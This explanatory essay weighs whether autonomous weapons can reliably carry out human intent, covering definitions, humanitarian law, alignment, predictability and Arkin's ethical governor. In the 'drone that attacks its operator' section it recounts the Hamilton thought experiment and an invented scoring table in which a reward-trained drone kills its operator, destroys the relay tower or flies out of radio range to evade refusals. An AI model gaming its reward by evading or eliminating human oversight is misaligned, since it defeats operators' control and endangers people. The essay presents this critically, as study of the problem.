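# Can autonomous weapons follow human intent reliably enough to be trusted with lethal force?

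## What an autonomous weapon is, and what intent and compliance mean

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Simple versions have long existed, and in 1907 states agreed to limits on sea mines that explode on contact. Newer ones combine better sensors with machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. They can look for a wider set of targets in busier places. Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported in November that the treaty's parties had given a group of government experts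 two more years to draw up an instrument and had left open whether it will be legally binding.

The person who activates such a weapon wants to destroy certain things, spare others, and serve some military purpose. The weapon has only the instructions and training that people gave it beforehand, and no person chooses the moment when it applies them. Supporters and opponents of these weapons disagree about how closely the result will match what the person intended, and how closely it needs to.

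### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, defines autonomous weapons as weapon systems that select and engage (apply force to) one or more targets without human intervention. This definition appears in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025. After a person switches the system on, its sensors measure such things as heat, movement, shape, speed, weight or sound. The system strikes when the readings fit a target profile, which is a generalised pattern that stands for a type of target. The user therefore does not choose, and probably will not know, which object or person will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where it will happen.

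An autonomous weapon in this sense doesn't need a computer or artificial intelligence. A landmine qualifies, because its sensor can be a pressure plate and its target profile a weight. The close-in guns that warships use to shoot down missiles also qualify. The American Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, searches for threats, tracks them, fires and checks whether it has destroyed them without operator input during the engagement, as the international lawyer Aurel Sari notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The ICRC also counts active protection systems, which defend vehicles against incoming projectiles, and certain loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to attack. A drone that recognises vehicle types with a trained neural network is in the same class.

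According to the ICRC, armed forces now typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and under the watch of an operator who can intervene. Mines are the exception, and the harm they did led most states to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997.

Several related technologies are not autonomous weapons. The pilot of a remotely operated drone picks the target and decides to fire. A missile that steers itself, or locks on to a target that a person has already chosen, is autonomous only in those functions. Software that recommends targets (a "decision-support system") applies no force, and a person has to act on the recommendation. These distinctions are harder to apply to a particular attack because public information often does not show how much a human contributed, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) also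 points out.

A weapon can be autonomous even if a person can turn it off. *Warfare* (2026), a short encyclopedia entry, gives the example of a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in its zone. Its commander can turn it off, but while it is on, it selects and engages targets by itself. The US Defense Department's definition expressly includes systems that an operator supervises and can override.

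Some scholars think this class is too broad to be of much use. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, object that it groups landmines and missile interceptors with the most sophisticated AI-enabled weapons. But narrower definitions also have problems. Britain's defence ministry used to call a system "autonomous" only if it could understand "higher-level intent and direction", which allowed the ministry to state that it had no fully autonomous weapons. Other scholars have required that the system can change its own internal states, and perhaps its own rules, as it operates. Lundgren and Wood reply that nobody could test such a weapon well enough to field it lawfully, so this definition would settle the debate in advance. They keep the broad definition as a base and add that the system must be a machine and that one in temporary disrepair still counts.

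### A loitering weapon with one hour to run

Suppose a commander expects an enemy armoured column to move against a river crossing that her troops hold. She orders the use of a loitering weapon, a small aircraft with a warhead that can circle until its sensors detect something that matches its target profile, then dive into it. The operator marks an area on the far side of the river, sets the target profile to armoured vehicles and the time limit to one hour, and launches the weapon. Nobody approves the strike itself. If the weapon finds no match within the hour, it disarms itself.

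The operator chose a category, an area and a period, and the weapon then found one vehicle in one place at one moment. Sari uses almost the same case to show that lawyers have not settled which of them selected the target. If "selection" covers both steps, even a fully autonomous weapon does not automate all of it, but if it covers only the second, the definition leaves out what the human contributed. He would focus on how the operator and the system divide the work.

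The chair of the UN expert group gave a similar interpretation in a September 2026 session, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations. The group's working definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of its purpose. A system falls within the definition when attackers name only a class of targets and the system determines which members of it to engage. The chair distinguished this from a specific group that the attackers have chosen, such as a particular enemy formation. On that reading, the loitering weapon over the river is clearly autonomous, and would be even without machine learning.

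### From the commander's purpose to the strike

Human intent is what the people who order and activate an attack want to strike, spare and achieve, including what they never wrote down. It changes form several times before the weapon strikes.

Intent starts as the commander's purpose. She wants the column stopped short of the crossing, the bridge behind it left standing because her own side will need it tomorrow, and the farms along the road unharmed. She would consider a strike on a burnt-out tank a waste. She has thought through some of this, but some would occur to her only if somebody asked. Her purpose may also rest on a mistake, such as a false report of where the column is, and that mistake can carry through every later step.

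Orders and rules of engagement (the standing instructions on when, against what and on whose authority troops may use force) put the purpose into words. "Attack armoured vehicles in the marked area for one hour" is short and clear, but it doesn't mention the bridge, the farms or the reason for the attack. A subordinate who knows the plan can fill in some of what is missing, or ask.

The next stage is the specification, the explicit form in which the machine receives the intent. It can be a target profile, rules, training data, or a reward, which is a score that training pushes the system to raise. At this stage, people have to translate words into measurements. They can roughly translate "armoured" into an outline and a heat pattern, but "enemy" is harder, and "still fighting" is harder still. The ICRC holds that the legal categories of combatant and military objective depend on context and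 values, and cannot be wholly reduced to a formula.

AI researchers face the same problem in software. In *The Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities that grew out of a conference of more than 100 participants, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) note that slight errors in a specification can produce unacceptable results when a system follows the specification literally and misses what the user meant. For instance, a chatbot trained to win users' approval can learn to pander to their opinions. Song and colleagues write about general-purpose AI, but their distinction between validation and verification also applies to weapons. Validation means checking that the specification and the finished system meet the user's needs, and verification means checking that the system meets the specification. A weapon can pass verification even if its target profile contains an error that only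 validation would expose.

Engineers then build the system. With a mine, little of the intent is lost at this step, because the fuse closes under the set weight. For a system that uses machine learning, the developer supplies thousands of images, some of armoured vehicles and some not, and training produces a program that separates the two. Nobody wrote down the features the program uses, and they may not be the ones a soldier would name. If most of the tanks in the images stood in open country in summer, the program may do worse with a tank under netting in the snow. Engineers call a difference between the conditions of training or testing and the conditions of use "distribution shift".

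According to the ICRC, whether an autonomous weapon hits the right target depends on the accuracy of its sensor, the software that compares sensor readings with the target profile, the mechanism that triggers the attack, and the accuracy of the strike itself. Darkness, bad weather, enemy deception, hacking or an unforeseen interaction with another system can disrupt these. The ICRC therefore considers autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. The weapon may miss, or it may make a selection error, in which it accurately hits the wrong thing.

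Circumstances can also change during the hour, even if every component works. Twenty minutes after launch, the column may turn back, or a crew may climb out of its tank with raised hands, but the weapon still has its original order.

### Three rules, and the people they bind

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, governs every strike in that hour. Three of its principles matter most for autonomous weapons.

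Distinction requires the parties to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. They may not attack civilians (except those taking a direct part in the fighting, and only while they do), civilian objects, or fighters who are out of action through wounds, sickness or surrender. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Tanks generally qualify by their nature, while other objects qualify only temporarily. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers but returns to purely civilian use before the strike arrives. Armoured vehicles are therefore a comparatively easy target to specify. If the operator had set the profile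 to the utility trucks that enemy soldiers also drive, similar trucks full of fleeing civilians could have triggered the weapon.

Proportionality forbids an attack when the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The attacker makes this judgement before the attack, case by case. A tank gives the same sensor reading in an empty field as it does beside a clinic, but the expected civilian harm is very different. The military advantage also varies. Destroying a vehicle may be worth much less than it was an hour earlier if its column has since given up its advance.

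The rule of precautions in attack requires constant care to spare civilians. Commanders must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, give effective warning where circumstances permit, and cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful. A commander cannot cancel or suspend an attack by a loitering weapon with no radio link after launch. In the ICRC's view, the rules may require the commander to use a different weapon if a feasible one would let a person intervene to reduce the harm.

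These duties fall on people, not machines. The ICRC accepts that machines can perform technical tasks within an attack, but says humans must determine whether the attack is lawful and remain accountable for that judgment. It also maintains that a person always decides to launch the weapon, even though enthusiasts speak of the weapon's "decision". ThePrint reported in March 2026 that some participants in the Geneva talks see a gap in accountability and want new rules to close it.

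The ICRC therefore holds that the attack begins at activation, the last point at which a human can make the legal assessment. Before launch, the commander at the river must be satisfied that any strike the weapon could make would be lawful, anywhere in the marked area and at any time in the hour, allowing for changes she can reasonably foresee. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict constraints, and wants a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and limits the rest.

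Sari disagrees about the timing. He argues that the duty to verify a target applies to the actual vehicle the weapon strikes and lasts until someone or something has identified that vehicle, so the commander cannot fully meet it at launch. If he is right, part of the checking happens inside the machine after the last human has acted, and it becomes harder to defend the claim that no legal assessment may ever pass to a machine.

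### Alignment, reliability, predictability and compliance

People who say that a weapon "works" may mean that it is aligned, reliable, predictable or compliant. Alignment is how closely its behaviour matches human intent. The word need not imply that the machine has its own goals. Song and colleagues observe that most current alignment research concerns only whether AI behaves as its makers intended. Reliability is how often the weapon does what its specification requires under stated conditions. Predictability is how well its users can foresee what it will do where they actually use it. Compliance means that its use of force respects both IHL and the orders given.

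Suppose the enemy builds its armoured ambulances on the same hull as its troop carriers, and the person who wrote the target profile did not know this. In trials, the weapon found and hit vehicles with that outline 98 times in 100. Over the river, it finds and destroys a vehicle with that outline, which is an ambulance. A reliability test that scored the weapon against its profile would record this as a success. Alignment has failed, however, because the commander wanted to hit fighting vehicles. An engineer who had the profile and a photograph of the ambulance could have predicted the strike, but the operator could not.

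Compliance takes longer to judge. IHL protects the ambulance, but whether the commander broke the law depends largely on what she knew and what she tried to find out. The ICRC would consider the attack indiscriminate if she could reasonably have expected protected vehicles in the area to trigger the weapon, or if she launched it without knowing what else could trigger it.

The four can conflict in other ways too. If a commander wants civilian trucks burnt and her weapon burns them, the weapon is perfectly aligned with her intent, but she has committed a war crime. Another commander may privately hope that the leading tank will drive on into an ambush, but never mention it. If the weapon destroys that tank, it has hit a lawful target within its orders, but against her intent.

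Reliability and predictability are most likely to differ when conditions vary. A weapon that never recognises a vehicle in fog is unreliable there, but its users can predict that it will fail. One that does well on a test range may still be unpredictable in a town. The ICRC expects that users of swarms, in which many machines react to one another, would have only probabilities to rely on. It doubts that a commander could then anticipate the effects well enough to direct or limit them as the law requires.

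## The argument that intent and performance can never fully match

If engineers discover that a weapon mistakes armoured ambulances for troop carriers, they can correct its target profile. Many opponents of autonomous weapons believe that such corrections never come to an end, because there is always another case that nobody foresaw. They add that armed forces should not use a weapon that kills people while any such case remains. Written out in full, the argument has six steps:

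1. Human intent depends on context, and nobody can write all of it down.
2. A trained system therefore learns a substitute for the intent.
3. The conditions of use differ from the conditions of training, and the enemy works to make them differ.
4. Some divergence between the intent and the weapon's behaviour will therefore always remain.
5. Nobody can undo a wrongful killing.
6. No remaining divergence is therefore acceptable.

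Hartridge and Walker-Munro (2025), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the AI Alignment Problem*, start from the observation that killing people and destroying objects is easier than ensuring that a weapon kills only the right people and destroys only the right objects. They apply what AI researchers call the alignment problem, the difficulty of specifying what people actually want, to the testing of weapons and to the duty of states to respect humanitarian law.

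### What the orders leave out

A commander's intent is hard to write down partly because it keeps changing. Major Benjamin Zeskind, a US military lawyer, makes this point in *Brian Christian’s The Alignment Problem* (2025), his Lieber Institute review of a popular book about machine learning. Commanders pass on their intent in phone calls, emails, meetings and formal documents, and may revise it daily even when the fighting is light. A single sentence in a call can amount to a tactical order. Before an autonomous weapon could act on that sentence, programmers would have to interpret it, turn it into numbers, code it and test the result. Zeskind asks what shortcuts a military would take if the fighting moved faster than this process.

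He finds the same difficulty in the law. Two strikes can be identical in every fact on the ground, yet one is proportionate and the other excessive because of something nobody could observe from the battlefield, such as peace talks that opened that morning.

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who has studied how people work with machines for more than three decades, thinks military rules are incomplete by design. In *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, Suchman (2016) told a Geneva meeting of experts that a rule works because the person following it can judge on the spot how it applies. A soldier ordered to spare civilians brings common sense that the order doesn't contain. A machine's designers must state the conditions for action without ambiguity, but the law gives them no definition of a civilian that they could code. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions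 essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant.

Suchman limits her claim to weapons that target people, or vehicles and buildings with people in them. She excludes defensive systems that react to a clear signal from an incoming uncrewed device. This limit is sensible because an order to shoot down any missile that approaches the ship leaves much less to interpretation than an order to attack enemy fighters in a village.

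She also wrote in 2016, before large language models could answer many common-sense questions in text, so her statement that AI had made no progress in judging situations needs rechecking. But she put the burden of proof on those who claim that machines have this ability, and answering questions about a text does not show that a program can tell a fighter from a farmer through a camera.

### A drone that attacks its operator

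Machine learning is meant to avoid the need to write down every instruction, but a system that learns from examples may pick up a pattern that only happened to accompany the right answer in training. Common Dreams' *Humanity's Final Arms Race* (2021), an opinion article, cites a neural network built for hospitals in Pittsburgh that treated asthma as lowering the risk from pneumonia. The usual explanation is that doctors gave asthmatic patients intensive care sooner, so fewer of them died. The pattern in the records was real, but a doctor who followed it would have sent home the patients most in danger.

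When a system is trained with a reward, the score substitutes for what people intend. The best-known military illustration comes from Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. At a London conference in May 2023, he described a simulated drone that earned points for finding and destroying surface-to-air missile sites, with a human operator giving the final permission. In his account, when the operator refused permission, the drone killed the operator for preventing it from earning points. According to Dawn's *US Air Force denies conducting rogue AI drone experiment* (2023), Hamilton also said that after further training not to kill the operator, the drone destroyed the communication tower that relayed the operator's commands.

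The scenario was a thought experiment and never happened, even in a simulation. Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report 'Anecdotal'* (2023) quoted an Air Force spokesperson who denied that the service had conducted any such simulation. Hamilton said that he had misspoken and that the idea came from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," he said in a correction recorded in the notes to an episode of Law and the Future of War, a podcast on which Hartridge and Walker-Munro discussed the case. Hamilton added that nobody would need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

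An invented example shows why. Suppose a drone finds ten missile sites and earns 10 points for each one it destroys. The operator permits strikes on six and refuses four. The drone holds fire only when it receives a refusal, so silence counts as permission. The story requires a rule like this, because if the drone could fire only after a "yes", killing the operator would gain it nothing. The designer starts with points for sites alone, then adds a 200-point penalty for killing the operator, and then another 200-point penalty for destroying the tower.

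| What the drone does | Points for sites only | Penalty for killing the operator added | Penalty for destroying the tower added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the four refusals | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Kills the operator, then destroys all ten sites | 100 | −100 | −100 |
| Destroys the tower, then all ten sites | 100 | 100 | −100 |
| Flies behind hills where the radio doesn't reach, then destroys all ten sites | 100 | 100 | 100 |

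Training favours whatever behaviour scores highest, and obedience doesn't score highest in any of the three columns. Each penalty rules out one bad outcome that the designer has thought of, but it doesn't include the operator's reason for refusing, so the next way around the refusal still scores higher than obeying it.

The designer could make the drone wait for a "yes". The drone would then score highest by obtaining the most approvals, for instance by sending the operator pictures that leave out the neighbouring village. Alternatively, the designer could subtract 50 points for every site destroyed against the operator's wishes, even if the refusal never reached the drone. Obeying would then score 60, while flying behind the hills would score 100 minus 200, or −100. This penalty works only because an operator has already judged each of the ten sites. An autonomous weapon has no operator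 to judge each target, so it must learn in training how to judge sites that nobody has seen. To train it, the designer again has to specify what the operator wants.

Heavier penalties cause a different failure, in which the system avoids acting at all. Zeskind cites an example from Christian's book in which a program that earns points for staying alive in a video game can stand in a safe corner and do nothing. Suppose that the drone, now deciding alone, gains 10 points for destroying a permitted site and loses 500 for destroying a forbidden one. If it is 95 per cent sure that a site is permitted, a strike has an expected score of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 500 = −15.5 points, so it does better by not firing. It would fire only when it was more than about 98 per cent sure. Whoever chose the figure of 500 has decided that destroying one forbidden site cancels out destroying fifty permitted ones. According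 to the Lieber Institute review, the United States has avoided committing itself to such weights in order to keep its legal and operational flexibility.

Hamilton's story fits systems that learn whole courses of action from rewards. It applies less well to a loitering weapon that only compares camera images with a learned pattern. Such a weapon doesn't pursue a score while it flies and can't plot against anyone. It uses the pattern as a substitute for human intent, and it will fail by hitting things that resemble its targets.

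Some AI researchers consider overly literal machines an outdated worry, because chatbots usually understand what people mean. Steven Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that chatbots behave this well because they learned by imitation. He expects the literal failures to return in systems trained mainly on rewards, because developers write reward functions in code rather than ordinary language. His forecast is about future AI in general, but it would clearly apply to a weapon trained on a coded score. Neither his forecast nor Hamilton's story shows how often training would produce such behaviour, or how often developers would miss it.

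The philosopher Nathan Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, accepts that the imaginary drone has an alignment problem, but objects that critics used the story to call for human control over weapons even though the drone in it was under human control. He also argues that developers test weapons to find faults like this one. A drone that fired on its operator in a trial would fail the Pentagon's review, and its developers would have to fix it, or abandon it if they could not reduce the risk enough.

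### A different war from the one in the data

A weapon that has learned a good substitute for its users' intent can still fail when the world changes. The Lieber Institute review cites the computer scientist Moritz Hardt's remark that a model trained on data predicts the future by assuming it will resemble the past. Zeskind doubts that this assumption holds for war, because a war in the South China Sea would not look like the one in Ukraine, and would look different in fifteen years than in three. Developers could keep collecting data and retraining, but he expects the data to be nearly always out of date by the time anyone fights with the retrained weapon.

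War also differs from most settings where machine learning has succeeded because the enemy is trying to make the system fail. Suchman points out that combatants work hard to discover their opponents' assumptions and then violate them. An army that learned how the loitering weapon over the river identified tanks could hide its own under frames shaped like farm trailers, or place heated decoys with a tank's outline next to a clinic. If a developer trained the weapon on those tricks, the army would use new ones the following month.

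Suchman concludes from this that reliably identifying lawful human targets is at best an unsolved problem for machines, and in her view an unsolvable one. People who reject her conclusion still tend to accept that some divergence will remain. Wood writes that testing can keep failures to an acceptable minimum but that they will never disappear, partly because adversaries keep looking for ways to undermine a weapon. The two sides therefore disagree little about the first four steps, at least if "some divergence" means any divergence, however small.

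### Tracking human reasons

If a weapon can't match human intent perfectly, it matters how close it comes, and a count of correct hits measures this poorly. The most developed alternative is in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. The phrase "meaningful human control" is from the Geneva debate, where it refers to the demand that people, not algorithms, remain in control of decisions to use lethal force. The paper's main condition for such control is that a system must "track" the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it.

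The idea of tracking comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Nozick held that a person knows something only if her belief would have been different had the facts been different. A thermometer tracks temperature in this sense, because the mercury would stand lower if the room were colder. A military system that has to report whether children are present at a target tracks that fact if it would report them when they are there and not when they are absent.

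The second demand is that a weapon's behaviour must follow the reasons of the people behind it, so that it would act differently if those reasons were different. If the figures at the target turned out to be young men carrying explosives, the commander might have good reason to change the plan, and the system should change its behaviour accordingly.

A system can have a perfect record and still fail this test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs and classified every new picture correctly. It relied on the background, because most of the wolves in the training pictures stood in snow and the huskies did not, so it would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. Similarly, the loitering weapon at the river might destroy twenty enemy troop carriers in a row and still not be tracking the commander's reasons, if it would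 also have destroyed an identical vehicle carrying wounded soldiers.

Their military example is a British ship's gun in the Falklands War, which they say classified an incoming Argentine Exocet missile as friendly because Britain's French allies used the same type. The story is doubtful, since the Royal Navy fitted that gun, the Goalkeeper, only after the war, but it illustrates the difference between a missile that is friendly and a missile of a type that friendly forces usually have.

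In 2018 Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agreed with critics that the robots of the day could not follow the reasoning that the law requires or adjust to a changing battlefield. Such robots would therefore not be under meaningful human control if they began attacks there without supervision. But the condition the two set for such control does not demand perfection, and they say that people may need to set a reasonable threshold for how reliably a system must respond, depending on its purpose. Designers can also meet the condition by simplifying the system's surroundings, much as a separate lane spares a self-driving car from dealing with cyclists. The two explicitly leave open the possibility that future, highly autonomous weapons could qualify.

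As with alignment, a weapon can meet the condition and still serve a commander who has knowingly ordered an unlawful attack. The designer, the legislator and the commander can also disagree, so someone has to decide whose reasons count. For control, the two philosophers also require that at least one person in the chain understands what the system can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible for it.

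### From some error to no error

Almost everyone accepts that a wrongful killing cannot be undone, but people disagree about what follows from that. Christian's book describes a precautionary principle that designers should make systems lean against irreversible or high-impact actions when the systems are uncertain. In the Lieber Institute review, Zeskind recommends this principle for weapons that attack ground targets from the air. He also worries about training, because systems that learn from rewards learn by failing, often many times, and a failure by such a weapon can kill civilians. Developers could train the system in simulation, where its failures kill nobody, but they would then be relying on the simulation to resemble the war.

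A principle of caution that requires a weapon to hold fire when a target is in doubt does not imply that nobody may use the weapon if it could ever be wrong. Zeskind claims only that the failures may do too much harm for a benefit that nobody has yet argued for persuasively. Suchman does conclude that states should prohibit weapons that select human targets, but only because she thinks that developers cannot encode distinction reliably and that a weapon without it violates humanitarian law. Her argument would no longer hold if a machine could distinguish well enough, even if it still made occasional mistakes.

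Every lethal weapon also causes irreversible harm, and holding back can too. If the armoured column crosses the river because the commander didn't launch, the deaths of the soldiers it kills there are also permanent. That permanence is a reason for great care in deciding when to use force, but it does not by itself make the acceptable amount of error zero.

### Never zero, never fully known, or never small enough

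People who say that a weapon can "never" be fully aligned may mean that the gap between intent and behaviour will never be zero. This is true, but it is also true of artillery and piloted aircraft. Wind, a worn barrel or a map error can make a shell land away from where the gunner intended. Wood recalls that in 2007 the computers of six American F-22 fighters crashed when the aircraft crossed the international date line, disabling much of their navigation and communications.

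Orders to soldiers also leave a gap between intent and performance. "Hold the bridge" leaves out nearly everything the commander has in mind, and the people who carry it out may misunderstand it, panic or take revenge. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller (2023) objects that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an imaginary human who sees accurately, reasons well and reliably turns thought into action. If any gap were enough to justify a ban, states would have to give up artillery and infantry too. A pacifist might accept that, but most opponents of autonomous weapons are not arguing for pacifism, so they need a further premise to justify their ban.

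Others may mean that the gap will never be fully known. This objection is more serious, because a commander can allow for an error she understands. Artillery officers, for example, have tables showing how widely shells scatter at a given range. There is no comparable table of everything that might match a pattern inside a neural network, and Zeskind notes that the network's many layers hide the path from input to output. A commander who has no idea what might trigger her weapon can't make the legal assessment the Red Cross expects of her before launch.

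But commanders never have full knowledge of their soldiers either, and the law holds them only to what they could reasonably foresee. The commander at the river needs to know only how her weapon will behave in one marked area for one hour. Whether tests can establish that is a question about the limits of testing, but if they can't, she should not launch. The argument that intent and performance can never fully match is therefore a good one only against weapons whose behavior their users cannot foresee well enough.

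The argument could also mean that the gap between intent and performance will never be small enough to trust these weapons with lethal force. That claim would justify a ban if true, but it combines a prediction about technology with a judgement about how much error people should tolerate, and the argument's six steps include neither. It could also be true in some settings and false in others. A weapon that picks out fighters in a crowded town may never be good enough, while one that shoots down missiles over open sea may have been good enough for decades. If the standard is human soldiers, the claim depends on how well soldiers perform, and Heller thinks machines will eventually comply with the law better than soldiers do.

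### Missing a target and choosing the wrong one

The best candidate for the further premise is that autonomous weapons err differently from guns. When a gunner aims at an ammunition depot and the shell lands eighty metres away, the depot was still the target. The error is physical and stays near the point of aim, so before firing, the commander can find out what stands within a few hundred metres and weigh the likely harm against the advantage of destroying the depot.

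A loitering weapon can select the wrong target anywhere it can search. It may select and strike an ambulance several kilometres from the nearest enemy vehicle, and better steering would make it more likely to hit the ambulance. Because the commander does not choose an aim point, she cannot protect people by keeping it away from them.

Such errors also repeat. Common Dreams compares a flawed algorithm to a runaway gun that keeps firing after the trigger is released, and warns that software working exactly as designed can spread a mistake very quickly. If one weapon mistakes a certain model of ambulance for a troop carrier, a thousand others with the same target profile are likely to do so whenever that model appears. Soldiers who confuse the two will do so on different occasions and for different reasons, and some will have doubts and ask.

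The law gives some weight to this difference. It forbids indiscriminate attacks, including those not directed at a specific military objective and those using weapons that cannot be so directed. Wood grants in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* that if a weapon is significantly unreliable or unpredictable, it is hard to see how anyone could direct it adequately. Even when a gun is inaccurate, a person has aimed it at something.

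People also choose the wrong target. Soldiers shoot at the wrong vehicle, and an observer who mistakes a wedding for a gathering of fighters can direct accurate shellfire at the guests. But in that case a person has looked at this particular crowd and judged it, could have noticed the bride, and can later be asked to explain. If this difference is what matters, then the objection is to a machine choosing the target, and it doesn't depend on perfect alignment being impossible. It would hold even if machines chose wrongly less often than people.

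If what matters is how often a weapon selects the wrong target, then whether to trust it depends on where people use it. In the same article, Wood argues that critics wrongly judge the reliability of the system alone, without considering the people who use it. A commander can keep a weapon away from places where protected things resemble its targets. Very little over open sea resembles an anti-ship missile, but in a town full of refugees, a profile for utility trucks will match hundreds of civilian vehicles. The danger of selection errors is therefore a strong reason to prohibit weapons that search for people, or for common vehicles, among civilians. Opponents who want to ban every autonomous weapon would have to show that such errors are intolerable even where they are very rare, or that a machine should never choose whom to kill.

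## The argument that a machine can carry out intent better than a person

If the commander at the river doesn't launch her loitering weapon, she will have to send people to stop the armoured column. Suppose she sends a team with anti-tank missiles. They haven't slept for two days, they lost a friend that morning, and the first vehicle they see could kill them if they wait to be sure what it is. They may go against her intent by firing too early, at the wrong vehicle, or at a crew that has already climbed out with raised hands.

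Supporters of autonomous weapons say that the fair comparison is with a human team. A machine doesn't get tired or angry, or seek revenge. It can wait for a better look at a doubtful vehicle, because no crew dies if the vehicle is hostile and shoots first. It also keeps to its target profile within the area and time the operator set, whereas a soldier may chase a retreating tank past the boundary or stretch an order to cover something he already wanted to destroy.

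Only some of these advantages come from autonomy. A remote drone pilot can also hold fire at no personal risk, so the commander could have that benefit while a person still chose each target, at least until the enemy jammed the radio link. Waiting can also lead to deaths elsewhere, because the tanks will reach her troops if the weapon holds fire until its hour runs out.

Following orders exactly also has a drawback. A soldier who departs from the words of an order sometimes defeats its purpose, but sometimes serves it, for instance by holding fire when he notices that an armoured vehicle is carrying stretchers. A machine that keeps strictly to its specification avoids the harmful departures but also loses the helpful ones. Whether it follows the commander's intent more closely than a soldier would depends on how much of that intent the specification contains, and on how often soldiers' departures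 do harm rather than good.

### The American case for commanders' intent

The United States has made this argument officially in Geneva. In *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the UN expert group, it said the key issue was whether machines help carry out what commanders and operators intend. It rejected "human control" as the goal because a person can control a weapon without exercising judgement, for example by reflexively pressing a button to approve every strike. Taking control away can also serve a person's intent. A US Air Force system takes over an aircraft that is about to fly into the ground and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed.

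The US idea of intent is fairly broad. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons aims to minimise "unintended engagements", which include any use of force that damages people or objects the operators did not mean to target. The United States adds that even a strike on an authorised target can be unintended if the situation has changed since the authorisation, for example because of a ceasefire. The directive therefore requires a weapon to finish its attack within the time its users intended, or else to stop or ask for further instructions. By this standard, a strike on an armoured ambulance that matched the target profile would count as a failure, even though the weapon met its specification.

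In *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020), a statement to the same group, the US delegation listed ways autonomy might reduce the risk to civilians. These included automating target selection, for speed and accuracy, and reducing the need to fire immediately in self-defence.

In the 2018 paper, the United States cites weapons already in service as evidence. Hellfire and Javelin missiles home in on a target that a person has identified, and SMArt 155 artillery shells can sense a programmed category of target and steer towards it. The United States concludes that such weapons carry out their users' intentions better than weapons without sensors and programming. This is hard to dispute for Hellfire and Javelin, but they reduce the risk of missing a target that a person has already selected, so they provide little evidence about selection errors. The shells do select targets, but the paper gives no figure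 for how often they select the wrong ones.

The *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) distinguish more carefully between striking a chosen target more accurately and engaging targets that the commander did not know of when she activated the weapon. In the second case, they say, she can respect the principle of distinction by using the weapon inside an area that is itself a military objective, such as an enemy headquarters complex. She can also rely on the weapon's ability to pick out military objectives if it does so with "sufficient reliability", as with a system that consistently selects incoming projectiles. The commentaries don't say how reliable a weapon must be when targets are harder to identify.

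For fully autonomous weapons, the US position depends on a claim about how well they perform. In a 2024 submission to the UN, the United States described the most important issue as whether people can rely on these weapons to select and engage targets.

### Software that refuses to fire

The American approach leaves legal judgement with the commander. The 2018 paper says that nothing requires the machine itself to assess whether a target is a military objective. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, took a more ambitious approach, designing software that would check every attack against the law and block the unlawful ones. The US Army funded the work, which he described in a 2007 technical report and in his book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). Arkin claimed that such a robot, though it might not be perfect, could eventually behave more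 ethically than soldiers do in the same circumstances.

He called the main component an "ethical governor", after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the software that proposes actions and the weapon that carries them out, and works roughly as follows:

1. Before the mission, people encode the law of war and the rules of engagement as constraints. Some forbid an attack and others require one. An operator authorises the mission and accepts responsibility for it.
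2. During the mission, the robot's ordinary control software proposes an action. The governor lets it pass if it involves no lethal force.
3. If the action is lethal, the software checks whether it has identified the target with enough certainty.
4. It then checks the prohibitions. A single violation, such as a target inside a protected site, blocks the attack.
5. It next looks for a rule that positively requires the attack. If it finds none, the robot holds fire, so the default answer is no.
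6. Finally, it estimates the civilian harm from different weapons, aim points and firing positions, and looks for a combination that would destroy the target with the least harm. If the harm would be excessive in every case, the robot doesn't fire.

After an attack, another component, which Arkin modelled on guilt, compares the actual damage with the estimate. If the damage was worse than expected, the component restricts the weapons the robot may use for the rest of the mission.

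He and his colleagues tested the governor in simulation. In one scenario, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because the rules protected cemeteries. They based the scenario on a 2006 case in which US forces in Afghanistan held fire on a group of Taliban at a funeral.

The checks are simple for a computer to run, but the information they require is hard to get. To apply a rule against firing on people who have surrendered, the software must identify who has surrendered. To protect a clinic, it needs a map that shows the clinic or sensors that can recognise one. The last step requires the number of civilians nearby, the effect of each weapon on the surrounding buildings, and a value for the target's military importance. A person has to supply that value, and it can go out of date while the weapon is in the air.

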